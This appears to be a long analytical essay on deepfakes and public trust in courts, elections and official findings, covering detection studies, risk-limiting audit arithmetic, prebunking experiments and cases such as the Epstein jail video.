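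The International Criminal Court has no juries, so the American question of what a jury may see hardly arises there. Its judges both admit and weigh the evidence, and they must publish full reasons. The court is still exposed to the deepfake defence, because its prosecutors often depend on footage filmed by people they cannot find or call as witnesses. In 2017 it issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, Mahmoud al-Werfalli, that relied heavily on videos of executions posted on social media. He was killed in 2021, so the judges never had to decide at trial whether the videos were genuine. Sceptics can examine a judgment that explains how the judges traced each clip, but few people in the affected country are likely to read it.

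### What people and software can detect

Much of this argument depends on judges and jurors being unable to recognise a fake by looking at it. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier tested this by asking 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, participants did slightly but significantly worse than chance, and legal training did not help. Their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, as they felt surest about the medium they judged worst.

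People too readily accepted synthetic images and audio as genuine, and too readily dismissed genuine video and text as fake. For jurors shown a video, general suspicion may therefore already be a bigger problem than gullibility, which helps anyone who uses the deepfake defence. A forged photograph or voice message is more likely to be believed than a forged video.

These results weaken but do not defeat Capra's case that judges will spot fakes better than jurors because they will see more of them, since a judge under the draft rule would not decide by looking alone. In *Mendones*, the California case with the fake witness video, the judge noticed the flat voice and mismatched lips, but also found that the file's metadata listed an iPhone 6, while the plaintiffs' story required a much newer phone. Only someone who can inspect the file can find that kind of clue. The judge threw out the lawsuit,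 but remained suspicious of other exhibits and admitted lacking "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to check them.

Software might supply the expertise. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in small disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food, torn clothes and receipts. They used six image generators to make a matching fake of each, then asked 136 members of the public and four AI models to tell the real photographs from the fakes. People were right 64.8% of the time overall, but only 48.5% and 51.0% on pictures from the two best generators, which is no better than guessing.

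The AI models made the opposite kind of error. They never called a real photograph fake, but they caught on average only 5.9% of the fakes from the hardest generator. Suppose a judge initially thinks a photograph is equally likely to be real or a fake of that kind. If a model calls it real, the chance that it is real rises only to about 51.5%, because the model calls nearly everything real. If a model calls it fake, that is more informative but not decisive, because a model that made no mistakes on 200 real photographs could still have a true error rate of up to about 1.5% on real photographs. At that rate, the chance that the photograph is fake would be about 80%.

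Tan and colleagues found that people and AI models mostly made different mistakes, and they recommend combining trained human reviewers, AI screening and records of where a file came from. Combining people and models helps when each does better than chance. On the hardest pictures, people were guessing and the models missed nearly everything, so most of the help would have to come from evidence outside the picture, such as records of the file's origin. OpenAI, Google and others have since replaced the models tested, and the newer ones may do better, but image generators have also improved.

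Jurors decide as a group, and a group may notice things that one person misses or persuade itself to doubt a genuine clip. The mock trial that the Academy of Social Sciences describes is a better test of these effects than asking individuals to sort pictures.

### Confidence in the courts

Americans' confidence in their courts has fallen, but probably not because of deepfakes. Gallup reported in December 2024 that the share of Americans with confidence in the judicial system had dropped from 59% in 2020 to a record low of 35%. The typical figure in other wealthy democracies was about 55%, close to the 54% the OECD found for trust in courts in 2025. People in those countries have heard about deepfakes too, so the American decline probably has a cause specific to the United States.

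Politics seems to be the main reason the Supreme Court's approval ratings have changed. In the Marquette poll, approval fell from 66% in September 2020 to 38% in July 2022, just after the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Approval was higher by July 2026, even though fakes had become far more convincing. Worry about fabricated evidence may still have had a small effect that these polls cannot detect.

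### The evidence or the event

Charles Nesson, a Harvard law professor, argued in *The Evidence or the Event?* (1985) that courts aim for accuracy but also need verdicts that the public will accept as statements about what happened. People who hear "he did it, so he is being punished" learn not to do it, but if they hear instead that "the evidence against him was strong enough", they may learn only to avoid leaving evidence.

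In one of Nesson's examples, a blue bus hits a pedestrian at night. One company runs 80% of the town's blue buses, and there is no other evidence. It is 80% likely that the company's bus did it, more than a civil case normally requires, yet courts would not let a jury find the company liable. Nesson thinks this is because everyone would see the verdict as a bet. The psychologist Gary Wells tested a similar story in *Naked Statistical Evidence of Liability* (1992). People thought the company about equally likely to be responsible whether the evidence was its share of the traffic or an attendant's record that was right 80% of the time. But they were much less willing to hold it liable based on its share of the traffic.

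Deepfakes could turn many verdicts into bets of this kind. Some detection tools report a score, such as an 86% likelihood that a video is fake. A conviction that depended on a video scored as 10% likely to be fake would be a statement about a program's output, whereas the woman in *Amyda* could identify her bedroom and his tattoo. Even if both kinds of evidence were equally reliable, Nesson's argument implies that the public would more readily accept a verdict based on an identification like hers, and Wells's result suggests that jurors would more readily reach one.

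Nesson also thought that the silence of juries helps people accept verdicts. Jurors do not explain their decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether a verdict depended on one doubtful exhibit. This protects the conviction in *Amyda* from people who distrust the video, since jurors may have convicted mainly on the victim's testimony. It would protect a wrongful conviction just as well, as happened to the sub-postmasters. A court that cares only about acceptance would have reason to hide its doubts about a recording, although it might lose that acceptance if somebody later showed that the recording was fake.

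### Designs that help accuracy, acceptance or both

Requiring corroboration before a jury may see a contested recording would fit Nesson's argument, because a second witness makes the verdict sound like an account of what happened, but it would do much less for accuracy. Suppose that parties offer 100 uncorroborated recordings, and 90 are genuine. A strict requirement would keep out the 10 fakes but also the 90 genuine recordings, many of them made by people who were alone with the person they accuse. It makes more sense to let juries see such recordings and to tell them why corroboration matters.

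Shifting the burden only after a specific challenge is milder because it leaves most recordings unaffected. The main choice is how specific the challenge must be. Legal Theory Blog reports that Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would require only a specific, articulable reason to believe that AI had generated or materially altered the item. The jolt in the casino footage might meet that test but fall short of the draft rule, which requires enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The lower bar would probably help people accept verdicts, because someone who can't afford an expert could still get an answer. But it would also let rich parties put poorer ones through many more hearings over genuine recordings.

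Neither version helps when nobody is there to object. Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, imagines a spouse who clones his voice, makes a threatening message and takes it to a courthouse to ask for a restraining order. He expects the judge would sign it every time. Judges often grant such orders at first without hearing the other side, so nobody can challenge the recording until later. Judges could ask for the phone itself, or the phone company's recording of the message, before extending an order beyond a few days.

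A neutral expert appointed by the judge would improve accuracy if the expert examined the device as well as the file. Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner quoted in the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, checks whether a photograph sits in the camera roll with consistent timestamps, location data and file names. A threatening message that appears in a screenshot but left no trace in the phone's message database is probably fabricated. A neutral expert would also reduce the advantage of the side with more money, and losers may find such an expert harder to dismiss than one their opponent paid. No experiment described here has tested whether they do, and someone who distrusts the judge may well distrust the judge's expert.

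The evidence on giving reasons is mixed. Decisions seemed fairer when people could follow them in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, but adding arguments did not help in the Finnish euthanasia study. A ruling on authenticity is closer to the legal cases that Chen and colleagues used, because it concerns a disputed fact rather than a policy. Judges could publish a short, plain explanation of why they admitted a contested recording and leave the jury's verdict unexplained. This would keep some of the protection that Nesson saw in silence, but readers would also know exactly which exhibit to attack.

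Broadcasting open hearings would let people who never visit a courtroom see how the judge treated each side, but the footage can also be used to make fakes. Two bills to allow cameras in federal courtrooms advanced in Congress in 2026, and the federal judiciary's policymaking body opposed them partly because of deepfakes, according to Law360's *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras*.

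Keeping cameras out does not prevent such fakes. Law360's *Deepfake Mocks Judge Spearheading Judiciary Deepfake Rule* reports that an AI-generated video portrays Furman, who sits in New York, as a maniacal Nazi who sent a private equity executive to prison "for being a Republican". An official recording of the real sentencing would have let viewers check the fake, but only if they looked for the recording.

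## Election results and the checks that losers can see

An election office that counts paper ballots can find out who won without a recording, whereas a court may have only a contested recording to go on. Each voter marks a ballot, poll workers store the ballots together, and if the losing side objects, people from both parties can recount them. Fabricated media can still persuade people, especially those on the losing side, that the count was crooked. Officials therefore have to count correctly and show the losers that they did.

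A ballot's value as evidence depends on its chain of custody rather than its appearance. To change a result, a forger would have to print false ballots, get them into sealed containers and remove the same number of real ones, because officials compare the number of ballots with the number of people who signed in to vote. Image generators do not make this easier. The protection requires paper ballots. Before losing the 2022 election, President Jair Bolsonaro claimed that Brazil's voting machines were insecure. The machines print no record that voters can check, so officials had no paper ballots to recount.

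### Where fakes still get in

Most voters learn about the count from news reports, politicians and clips on their phones, all of which can be faked. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake audio recording spread in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote, partly by buying votes. A recount could not have tested the vote-buying claim, because a bought ballot looks like any other.

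Genuine footage can have the same effect. In December 2020 Donald Trump's lawyers played clips from a security camera in an Atlanta counting centre and claimed that workers had pulled suitcases of illegal ballots from under a table. Investigators watched the full recording and found ordinary ballot containers. By then Georgia had counted all its roughly five million presidential ballots by hand, and Biden had won that count too. A hand count includes any illegal ballot that got into the pile, so it could not refute the lawyers' story, but the full recording, the sign-in records and the people who were in the room could.

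Fake statements by officials can do a different kind of harm by keeping people from voting. In January 2024, robocalls imitating President Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters to stay away from the Democratic primary. It would be just as easy to fake a call from a county clerk saying that the voting machines had failed, and few voters know their clerk's voice. Anyone who stayed home because of such a call would have a fair complaint that no recount could fix.

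A fake poll changes the result that voters expect without touching the ballots. In the summer of 2026 an unknown firm called Median Strategies published surveys of two prominent races. According to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America*, the firm's poll of Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor had Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley, who won by half a point. Its Los Angeles poll had Mayor Karen Bass nearly 12 points ahead of Nithya Raman, and Bass posted about it as a sign of momentum before deleting the post. In August the firm admitted faking both surveys and called them a social experiment on misinformation. Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old recent graduate, told *The Guardian* that he was behind it.

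Suppose one of Hong's supporters thought there was a 1% chance that somebody would rig the count against her, and that a rigged count would make her lose half the time. If she really had led by 23 points, she might lose an honest count only 1% of the time. Her defeat should then raise the supporter's estimate of the chance of rigging from 1% to about 34%. If an honest poll had shown a tie, she would lose an honest count half the time, and the estimate would stay at 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone can reason sensibly from a fake poll to a false suspicion. In the Wisconsin race, the fake poll was only one reason her defeat was surprising, since other observers also thought Hong was the clear favourite, and Axios reports no claim that anyone stole the primary.

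### The 2026 midterms

Most of the documented AI-generated material in the November 2026 midterms attacked candidates rather than the vote count. Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, and 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no notice that they were AI-generated (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

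The AI-generated advertisements seem to have achieved little. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. That is weak evidence by itself, because he might have won by more without the deepfakes.

Russian operatives spread AI-altered videos of celebrities and posts that imitated real news outlets (NPR, *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms*, 2026). Other videos, probably Russian, misused the names and photographs of real people to attack two Democratic Senate candidates (MPR News, *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people*, 2026). Two senior Democrats in Congress who had seen a classified assessment said that Russia was also encouraging distrust of voting machines, but they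 stressed that no country was trying to tamper with votes (Matishak, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*, 2026).

Some false stories about fraud needed no advanced technology. On election day a post claimed that the FBI had seized 20,000 fraudulent ballots in Houston, all marked for Democrats, and users shared it nearly 10,000 times. The FBI denied it. The photographs showed a vehicle marked as the FBI Atlanta office's and ballots from San Francisco, according to *美中期选举传言频现 多条被证伪* (2026), a round-up of false rumours by China's state broadcaster, 央视新闻. Another post claimed that a Texan who had died in 2010 was still on the voter roll, because a relative had received a text message reminding the dead man to vote. County records showed a living voter of the same name, in his forties, and the sender had used the wrong number. A third post presented a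 video as proof that investigators had just found a huge registration fraud in Pennsylvania. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Prove 2026 Massive Voter Registration Fraud Scheme in Pennsylvania* (2026) explains that the video showed a 2024 press conference.

Fact-checkers will not always have such easy clues. A current image generator could have put the right city on the FBI vehicle and copied the design of a Houston ballot. The FBI's denial and the county's records would still have been available, but people who suspect fraud may not believe government sources. Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real is not much help either. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, in which popular chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated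 images, audio or video, even their own.

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that election officials worry about the effect of fakes on trust, which they regard as their most valuable asset. Republicans lost confidence in the count that November, but their loss and their leaders' years of fraud claims explain that at least as well as fakes do.

### Checking a sample of the ballots

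Machines count most American ballots. If people doubt the machines, officials can count every ballot by hand, but this takes a lot of work because one ballot may list dozens of contests. In 2008, the statistician Philip Stark began developing a check that takes less work, the risk-limiting audit. Officials check only as many ballots as they need to support the reported result. The risk limit is the largest chance that they will stop without correcting the result if the reported winner lost.

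Officials begin by listing every container of ballots and how many it holds, so they can find, for example, the 312th ballot in box 40. They set the risk limit, often 5% or 10%, before looking at any ballots. Then they choose ballots at random. In Colorado, officials roll ten-sided dice in public, and a published formula turns the digits into a list of ballots. Nobody can know the list before the dice land, and afterwards anybody can run the formula to check that officials pulled the right ballots.

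Teams then find the sampled ballots and read the votes, usually with both parties present. If the sample supports the result strongly enough, the audit ends. Otherwise the teams draw more ballots, and if the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand and that count replaces the reported one.

In the simplest version, a ballot-polling audit, the teams only tally the votes in the sample, much as a pollster would. Mark Lindeman, Stark and Vincent Yates published the best-known method in 2012. Suppose officials report that Adams beat Baker by 60% to 40%. The auditors start with a score of 1 and multiply it by 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2, for each Adams ballot and by 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, for each Baker ballot. With a 5% risk limit, they stop when the score reaches 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20.

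If the race was really a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply the score by 1.2 or 0.8, so on average the score does not change. A gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The same limit applies to the chance that the audit score of a tied race ever reaches 20, and the chance is even smaller if Baker really won.

If Adams really got 60%, the logarithm of the score rises on average by 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or 0.0201, for each ballot. It has to reach ln 20, which is 3.00, so the audit takes about 149 ballots. When the margin m is small, the average rise is close to m²/2, which gives a rule of thumb:

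ballots needed ≈ 2 × ln(1 ÷ risk limit) ÷ m²

At a 5% risk limit, the rule gives an average of 150 ballots for a 20-point margin and 15,000 for a 2-point margin. Lindeman, Stark and Yates use a fuller formula that allows for the score overshooting its target. It gives 153 and about 15,030, so the rule is accurate enough for planning. Even when the reported result is correct, though, about one audit in ten would need twice as many ballots as the average.

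A ballot-comparison audit needs far fewer ballots, but it works only if the machines record how they read each one, because teams compare the paper with that record. One misread ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, so if a reported 20-point win is false, at least 10% of ballots must have been misread. The chance of drawing 29 ballots without finding an error would then be under 5%.

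| Reported margin | Ballot polling, average | Ballot comparison, if no errors appear |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 150 | 29 |
| 10 points | 600 | 59 |
| 5 points | 2,400 | 119 |
| 2 points | 15,000 | 299 |
| 1 point | 60,000 | 598 |

In practice, comparison audits sample more ballots than this to allow for a few harmless errors. The sample size hardly depends on how many people voted. Dalela, Kulyk and Schürmann (2021) report in *Voter Perceptions of Trust in Risk-Limiting Audits* that Denver officials checked 523 ballots in 2020 to confirm a result from about 394,000 votes at a 4% risk limit. They also calculate that, at a 1% risk limit, a comparison audit of Kenya's 2017 presidential election, with 15.6 million ballots, would have needed 166 ballots, and a ballot-polling audit about 1,100. Very close races need samples so large that sampling is hardly worthwhile. Georgia's margin in 2020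 was about a quarter of a percentage point, which at a 10% risk limit implies a sample of more than 700,000 ballots, so officials counted all of them.

An audit of this kind tests whether officials counted the paper ballots correctly. It doesn't test whether those are the ballots voters cast, so if somebody had stuffed the boxes, the audit would confirm the stuffed total. A forger who wants to discredit an audited result would therefore do better to fake a video of a break-in at the ballot store than one of a hacked machine, because counting the paper can show whether a machine miscounted but not whether somebody tampered with the ballots.

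### Whether audits persuade people

Dalela and colleagues suspected that people would find such small samples hard to believe. In March 2021 they described to 105 Americans an election with about three million votes and a margin between 0 and 20 points. They explained that officials would hand-check a sample of ballots and asked whether this would strengthen participants' confidence in the result. Then they asked how many ballots officials should check, told participants the number the method required, and repeated the first question.

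The share who expected the audit to strengthen their confidence fell from 70% to 44%, and the share who did not expect it to rose from 17% to 45%. A third of participants switched from a positive answer to a negative one. Among those who gave a usable figure, the median preference was for officials to check 6.9% of the ballots, or about 200,000. The method required checking between 51 and 2,372.

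The experiment shows that the number surprises people, but it probably exaggerates the damage. Most participants had just named a larger number, which made the real one look small, and no comparison group answered the question twice without seeing the real number. Participants also read that auditors were "99% certain" of the outcome, which misstates a 1% risk limit. The limit is the maximum chance that the audit misses a wrong result, not the chance that the result is wrong. Someone who had understood the gambling argument might have reacted differently.

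*What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, a 2023 working draft by Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,000 Americans. Some read only that a Democrat had won a presidential election, and others also read that an audit had confirmed the result. Mentioning the audit did not measurably change confidence. Adding that it had found a difference of 0.02% or 1% in the vote total slightly raised confidence that the right candidate had won, but not confidence that officials had counted votes as voters intended. Exact figures may make an audit sound more real, but only two of the nine estimates were statistically significant, so the gain may be due to chance.

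Jaffe and colleagues then showed people pairs of counties whose audits differed at random and asked which county's results were more reliable. Publishing the audit's results mattered most, and withholding them did the most harm. Checking 10% of ballots helped and checking 1% hurt, which fits the reaction to small samples in the study by Dalela and colleagues. The number of wrongly counted ballots the audit found (0, 10 or 100) had no consistent effect, so officials have little reason to hide small errors.

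People did care who ran the audit, but their preferences differed by party. Republicans and independents preferred an outside contractor, while Democrats trusted contractors less. Jaffe and colleagues attribute this to events in Arizona and Wisconsin, where Republican politicians hired outsiders to review the 2020 results and Democrats attacked the reviews as partisan. If one party chooses the contractor, an audit could therefore reassure that party's voters and alarm the other's. Having observers from both parties read the ballots avoids that choice, though this experiment did not test that approach.

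Officials can also show people how an audit works. In The Elections Group's *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence*, researchers surveyed more than 6,000 Americans just before the 2024 election and randomly showed them a graphic about either a real audit or recycling. The audit graphics raised confidence in elections in the place that was audited, and a graphic that broke the process into simple steps worked better than one that gave only the results. Confidence rose most among independents. People did not become more confident in their own local, state or national elections, so each office may have to explain its own audit. The summary of initial findings gives no effect sizes, so the gains may be small.

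Verified Voting's *Bridging the knowledge gap* reports that likely voters of all political leanings supported risk-limiting audits after learning about them. Verified Voting campaigns for these audits, and its survey of 800 people had no comparison group, so the support may partly reflect how the survey described the audits.

### Telling people how officials protect the vote

Explaining election security in general has a better record, at least in the short run. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in the United States and Brazil. In the first, 3,772 Americans read brief articles shortly before the 2022 midterms. One group read about Republican leaders, judges and governors who had accepted that Biden won in 2020. These sources should be more believable because they were speaking against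 their own side's interest. A second group read a "prebunking" message, which warned of false rumours about the coming election and explained the safeguards. The rest read about unrelated subjects such as cooking.

| Share who agreed | Unrelated articles | Sources speaking against interest | Prebunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Americans: Biden was the rightful winner | 71.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Republicans: Biden was the rightful winner | 32.5% | 43.8% | 38.5% |
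| All Brazilians: confident in the 2022 count | 56.6% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| Bolsonaro's warmest supporters: confident in the 2022 count | 20.0% | 28.5% | 28.2% |

The question about the rightful winner measures losers' consent more closely than most questions in this field because it concerns one particular result. Even the more persuasive of the two messages left more than half of Republicans unconvinced.

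Carey and colleagues questioned the Americans again in December 2022 and January 2023. Most effects were no longer detectable. The main exception was in December, when people who had read the prebunking articles still believed there had been less fraud. But the later estimates were not measurably different from the first ones, and 46% of participants had dropped out by January. The effects may have faded, or the remaining sample may have been too small to detect them. The Brazilian experiment, with 2,949 people in February 2023, had no follow-up.

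The third experiment tested whether the warning in the prebunking message contributed to its effect. Half of the Americans who read about safeguards first read a warning that political groups were using misleading tactics to confuse voters. The articles improved five of six measures of confidence and belief in fraud without the warning and none with it, although the differences between the two versions were mostly too small to be reliable. Among Republicans, belief in false claims about elections fell from 41% to 20% without the warning and to 24% with it.

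Ternovski and colleagues found that a warning about deepfakes made people doubt a genuine video. Election offices would therefore do better to explain their safeguards than to warn voters about fakes. Offices in the United States now have less help with this, because the federal cybersecurity agency whose material Carey and colleagues used no longer helps states respond to election misinformation.

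Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues tested a far larger intervention in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (March 2026). In the four days before the 2024 election, they recruited 871 conservative Republicans and randomly assigned them to study either election integrity or the three branches of government. The election course had about 24 modules, on subjects such as ballot custody and voting by non-citizens, with quizzes and an AI tutor. It corrected false claims by both parties. Participants earned $8.85 on average, partly for correct answers, but they were not paid for changing their minds.

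The course raised belief in the integrity of US elections by 9.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100 (0.64 standard deviations), and belief in the integrity of the 2020 election by 10.9 points (0.71 standard deviations). Two weeks later, the differences between the groups were 3.6 and 3.4 points (0.29 and 0.24 standard deviations), about a third of the original effects. The true two-week figures may be somewhat higher, because Stagnaro and colleagues assumed that anyone who did not return for the follow-up had gone back to their original view.

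Trump won the election between the two surveys, so the follow-up only shows that the lesson lasted among people whose side had just won. It might not last after a defeat. The participants had also agreed to a long study, so they may have been more open to new information than most. Giving the course to a tenth of a losing side of 70 million voters would cost about $62 million in payments alone, and the people most certain of fraud would probably not sign up. The study is more useful as evidence that partisans can change their minds when they learn the facts than as a program an election office could run.

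Changing people's minds may not change their behaviour either. Stagnaro and colleagues mention a field experiment in which mailing Californian voters information about ballot protections and tracking did not measurably increase turnout.

### Well-run election offices

Voters may also judge elections by how well their local office works. Ritter (2026), in *County Election Administration Promotes Voter Confidence in US Elections for Election Losers*, combined surveys of more than 50,000 Americans between 2012 and 2022 with a 19-part index of how well each county runs elections. The index includes waiting times, rejected postal ballots and whether the state requires audits. Ritter estimated how likely people were to be very confident in the count, depending on whether their party had won their state's last Senate race.

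| Very confident in the count of | Losers, worst county | Losers, best county | Winners, worst county | Winners, best county |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own vote | 63% | 71% | 75% | 73% |
| Their county | 52% | 60% | 68% | 60% |
| Their state | 43% | 45% | 64% | 50% |
| The whole country | 22% | 28–29% | 40% | 28–29% |

Ritter concludes that good administration closes the gap in confidence between losers and winners, but in these estimates it often does so because winners are less confident in well-run counties, not because losers are more confident. In those counties, confidence in the state count is 2 points higher among losers and 14 points lower among winners. An election office can hardly count that drop as a success. Ritter suggests that winners are less confident because they dislike rules that make it easier for the other side to vote.

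The columns also compare the two ends of the index, which few counties come near. A one-standard-deviation difference between counties is more typical, and it would raise losers' confidence in their own vote by only about one point. The study is observational, so well-run counties may differ from others in ways that Ritter's controls miss. The most believable finding is that losers trust the count of their own ballots more where the office works well, since they have seen that part for themselves. A good county clerk probably does little to change what losers think of counts elsewhere.

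### Checks that need no statistics

In Taiwan, each polling station counts its ballots when voting ends, and anyone can watch and film the whole count. A worker holds up one ballot at a time and calls out the choice, while another marks it on a large sheet on the wall. The station then posts its totals, so anyone can add up the totals from all stations and check the result.

No one person can watch every station, but a cheat would have to escape notice at all the stations involved. Suppose altering the result meant cheating at 100 stations, and at each there was only a 10% chance that someone present would notice and complain. The chance of getting away with it everywhere would be 0.9 to the 100th power, or about 1 in 38,000. Unlike a risk limit, this is not a guarantee, because nobody knows the real chance of detection, but people can understand it without knowing what a logarithm is.

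Public filming also gives critics material to misuse. After Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024, a clip spread in which a worker marked a vote for the wrong candidate. MyGoPen, a Taiwanese fact-checking service, found that the clip was edited and that workers had corrected the mistake after voters at the station noticed it. People can check a false clip from a count like this against the memories and recordings of supporters of different parties. This is much better protection than several recordings from one source, because rivals are unlikely to cooperate on a fake.

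On 3 March 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that because elections must be public, citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably without special technical knowledge. About two million Germans had voted in the 2005 federal election on electronic machines that stored votes without a paper record, and two voters, a physicist and his father, challenged their use. The court held that testing and certification by experts could not make up for a count that ordinary people had no way of checking.

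The German judges did not ban all voting machines, since a machine could also produce a paper record that people can count. They let the 2005 result stand because nobody had shown that the machines had made errors. In 2024, by contrast, Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential vote without finding a miscount. The German judges treated the ability to check a count as something voters deserve, whether or not it raises their confidence.

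A risk-limiting audit would only partly meet this standard. Anyone can watch the dice rolls used to choose the sample, see workers pull the ballots and read the marks, but a citizen without statistical training has to trust an expert about when the audit can stop. This still requires much less trust than accepting a machine's total, and any statistician, including one chosen by the losing party, can repeat the calculation.

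A full public count is harder to adopt in the United States than in Taiwan, where voters have to vote in person and get a separate ballot paper for each contest. American ballots combine many contests and often arrive by post. Officials could instead count one or two prominent contests in public and audit the rest. They could also check more ballots than the statistics require, which would improve accuracy as well as appearances. For a 20-point margin, checking 600 ballots instead of 150 would typically cut the chance of confirming a wrong result from 1 in 20 to less than 1 in 100,000.

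Satisfying people who want a share of the ballots checked is more expensive. In a state with three million voters, 5% is 150,000 ballots, and at a minute each, checking them would take about 60 people a week. A state could afford that, and it would address the objection Dalela and colleagues heard. But both their study and the one by Jaffe and colleagues asked people about imaginary elections, so nobody knows how many voters on the losing side of a real election would be won over by a larger sample.

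## Official findings when the government's own evidence is doubted

An official finding is a public body's statement of what happened, such as how a prisoner died or who interfered in an election. The body that issues it often holds the evidence, decides what to release, and sometimes employs the people under suspicion. No opposing party has a right to test the evidence before the finding is issued. A losing candidate can send observers to a recount, and a defendant can question the witness who vouches for a video, but people who doubt an official finding usually have no similar way to check it.

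In February 2026 a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* recounts that President Trump initially suggested another country could have fired it, and that Iran released a video as evidence that the missile was American. The US government has its launch records and Iran controls the site, so everybody else has to rely on evidence from one of the two parties to the war.

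### Doubt before deepfakes

Many Americans rejected the official finding that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in assassinating President Kennedy, long before anyone could generate a video. President Johnson appointed a commission under Chief Justice Earl Warren a week after the assassination in November 1963, and it reported this finding in September 1964.

Many Americans doubted that a lone gunman killed President Kennedy before the Warren Commission reported. According to Gallup's *Decades Later, Most Americans Doubt Lone Gunman Killed JFK* (2023), 52% of Americans thought immediately after the killing that others were involved, 29% thought one man had acted alone, and the rest were unsure. George Gallup wrote in December 1963 that these fears showed the need for a commission. Two years after the report, 50% still thought others were involved and 36% blamed one man. Even if the report caused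 the whole increase in belief in a lone gunman, it persuaded only about 7% of Americans.

By 1976, the share of Americans who believed in a conspiracy to kill Kennedy had risen to 81%. By then the country had been through Watergate, and Senate investigators had revealed CIA plots against Fidel Castro that the agency had kept from the Warren Commission. In March 1975 a national television audience also saw Abraham Zapruder's home film of the shooting for the first time. Kennedy's head jerks backwards in the film, and many viewers took this as proof of a shot from the front. These events fit the timing better than Gallup's explanation, which links the rise to the findings of a House committee that was set up only in September 1976 and did not report until 1979.

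The Zapruder film of President Kennedy's assassination was genuine, and most viewers believed it was. They rejected the Warren Commission's finding that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone because they trusted the film and distrusted the officials who had interpreted it. In 2023, 65% of Americans still believed in a conspiracy, and 29% blamed one man, the same share as in 1963. Synthetic media can therefore hardly explain why most people reject this finding.

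### Trust in federal information

AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 1,036 American adults between 29 July and 10 August. Only 13% had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about elections and politics, down from 22% in 2024, and 57% had little or none. Of the twelve subjects, trust was highest for information about crime, at 19%. In March, SSRS (2026) also found that fewer people trusted federal statistics than a year earlier.

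The table shows the share of each party that trusts federal agencies at least a moderate amount as a source of information about the government.

| | 2020 (Trump) | 2024 (Biden) | 2026 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 48% | 26% | 49% |
| Independents | 35% | 37% | 41% |
| Democrats | 56% | 72% | 41% |

Most of the change in trust follows the president's party, as it does for confidence in elections. Strong trust fell from 18% to 11% overall because it dropped from 30% to 12% among Democrats. It rose from 8% to 9% among Republicans and from 12% to 13% among independents. Neither of these two groups shows the general decline that growing awareness of fakes might have caused.

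The same survey asked what makes people likely to consider information factual. In 2020, 34% were extremely or very likely to do so if they had seen a photograph or video, compared with 29% in AP-NORC's 2026 survey, a difference that could be due to chance. The share unlikely to be convinced by a photograph or video rose from 18% to 26%, which is probably a real change. The share likely to be convinced by a federal agency's verification fell faster, from 29% in 2024 to 19% in 2026. An official's confirmation that a video is authentic may therefore persuade fewer people than the video itself.

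### Footage from a New York jail

Jeffrey Epstein, a financier awaiting trial for sex trafficking, died in a federal jail in August 2019. In July 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice and the FBI published a memo confirming that he had killed himself. The memo cited video of the common area outside his tier of cells and said it showed nobody entering any tier from about 10:40 pm until about 6:30 the next morning. It linked to what it called the "full raw" video and to an enhanced copy.

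The public could check the file, and its label turned out to be wrong. Dhruv Mehrotra of WIRED examined the metadata, the information that software stores inside a file, and reported in *The FBI's Jeffrey Epstein Prison Video Had Nearly 3 Minutes Cut Out* that somebody had joined two clips in Adobe Premiere Pro, saved the project several times over about three and a half hours, and cut 2 minutes and 53 seconds from the end of the first clip. The released video jumps from 11:58:58 pm to midnight. Uncut, the first clip would have lasted until about 12:01:51 am and overlapped with the second. Removing the overlap would be an innocent reason for the cut, but the metadata cannot show whether it was the reason.

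Attorney General Pam Bondi explained the gap differently, saying the jail's system reset every night and always lost that minute. In September 2025, the House Oversight Committee released 33,295 pages of records it had subpoenaed (*Oversight Committee Releases Epstein Records Provided by the Department of Justice*, 2025). CBS News reported that a fuller video Congress released the same day included the minute. The footage contradicted Bondi's explanation and undercut the theories about what the minute concealed.

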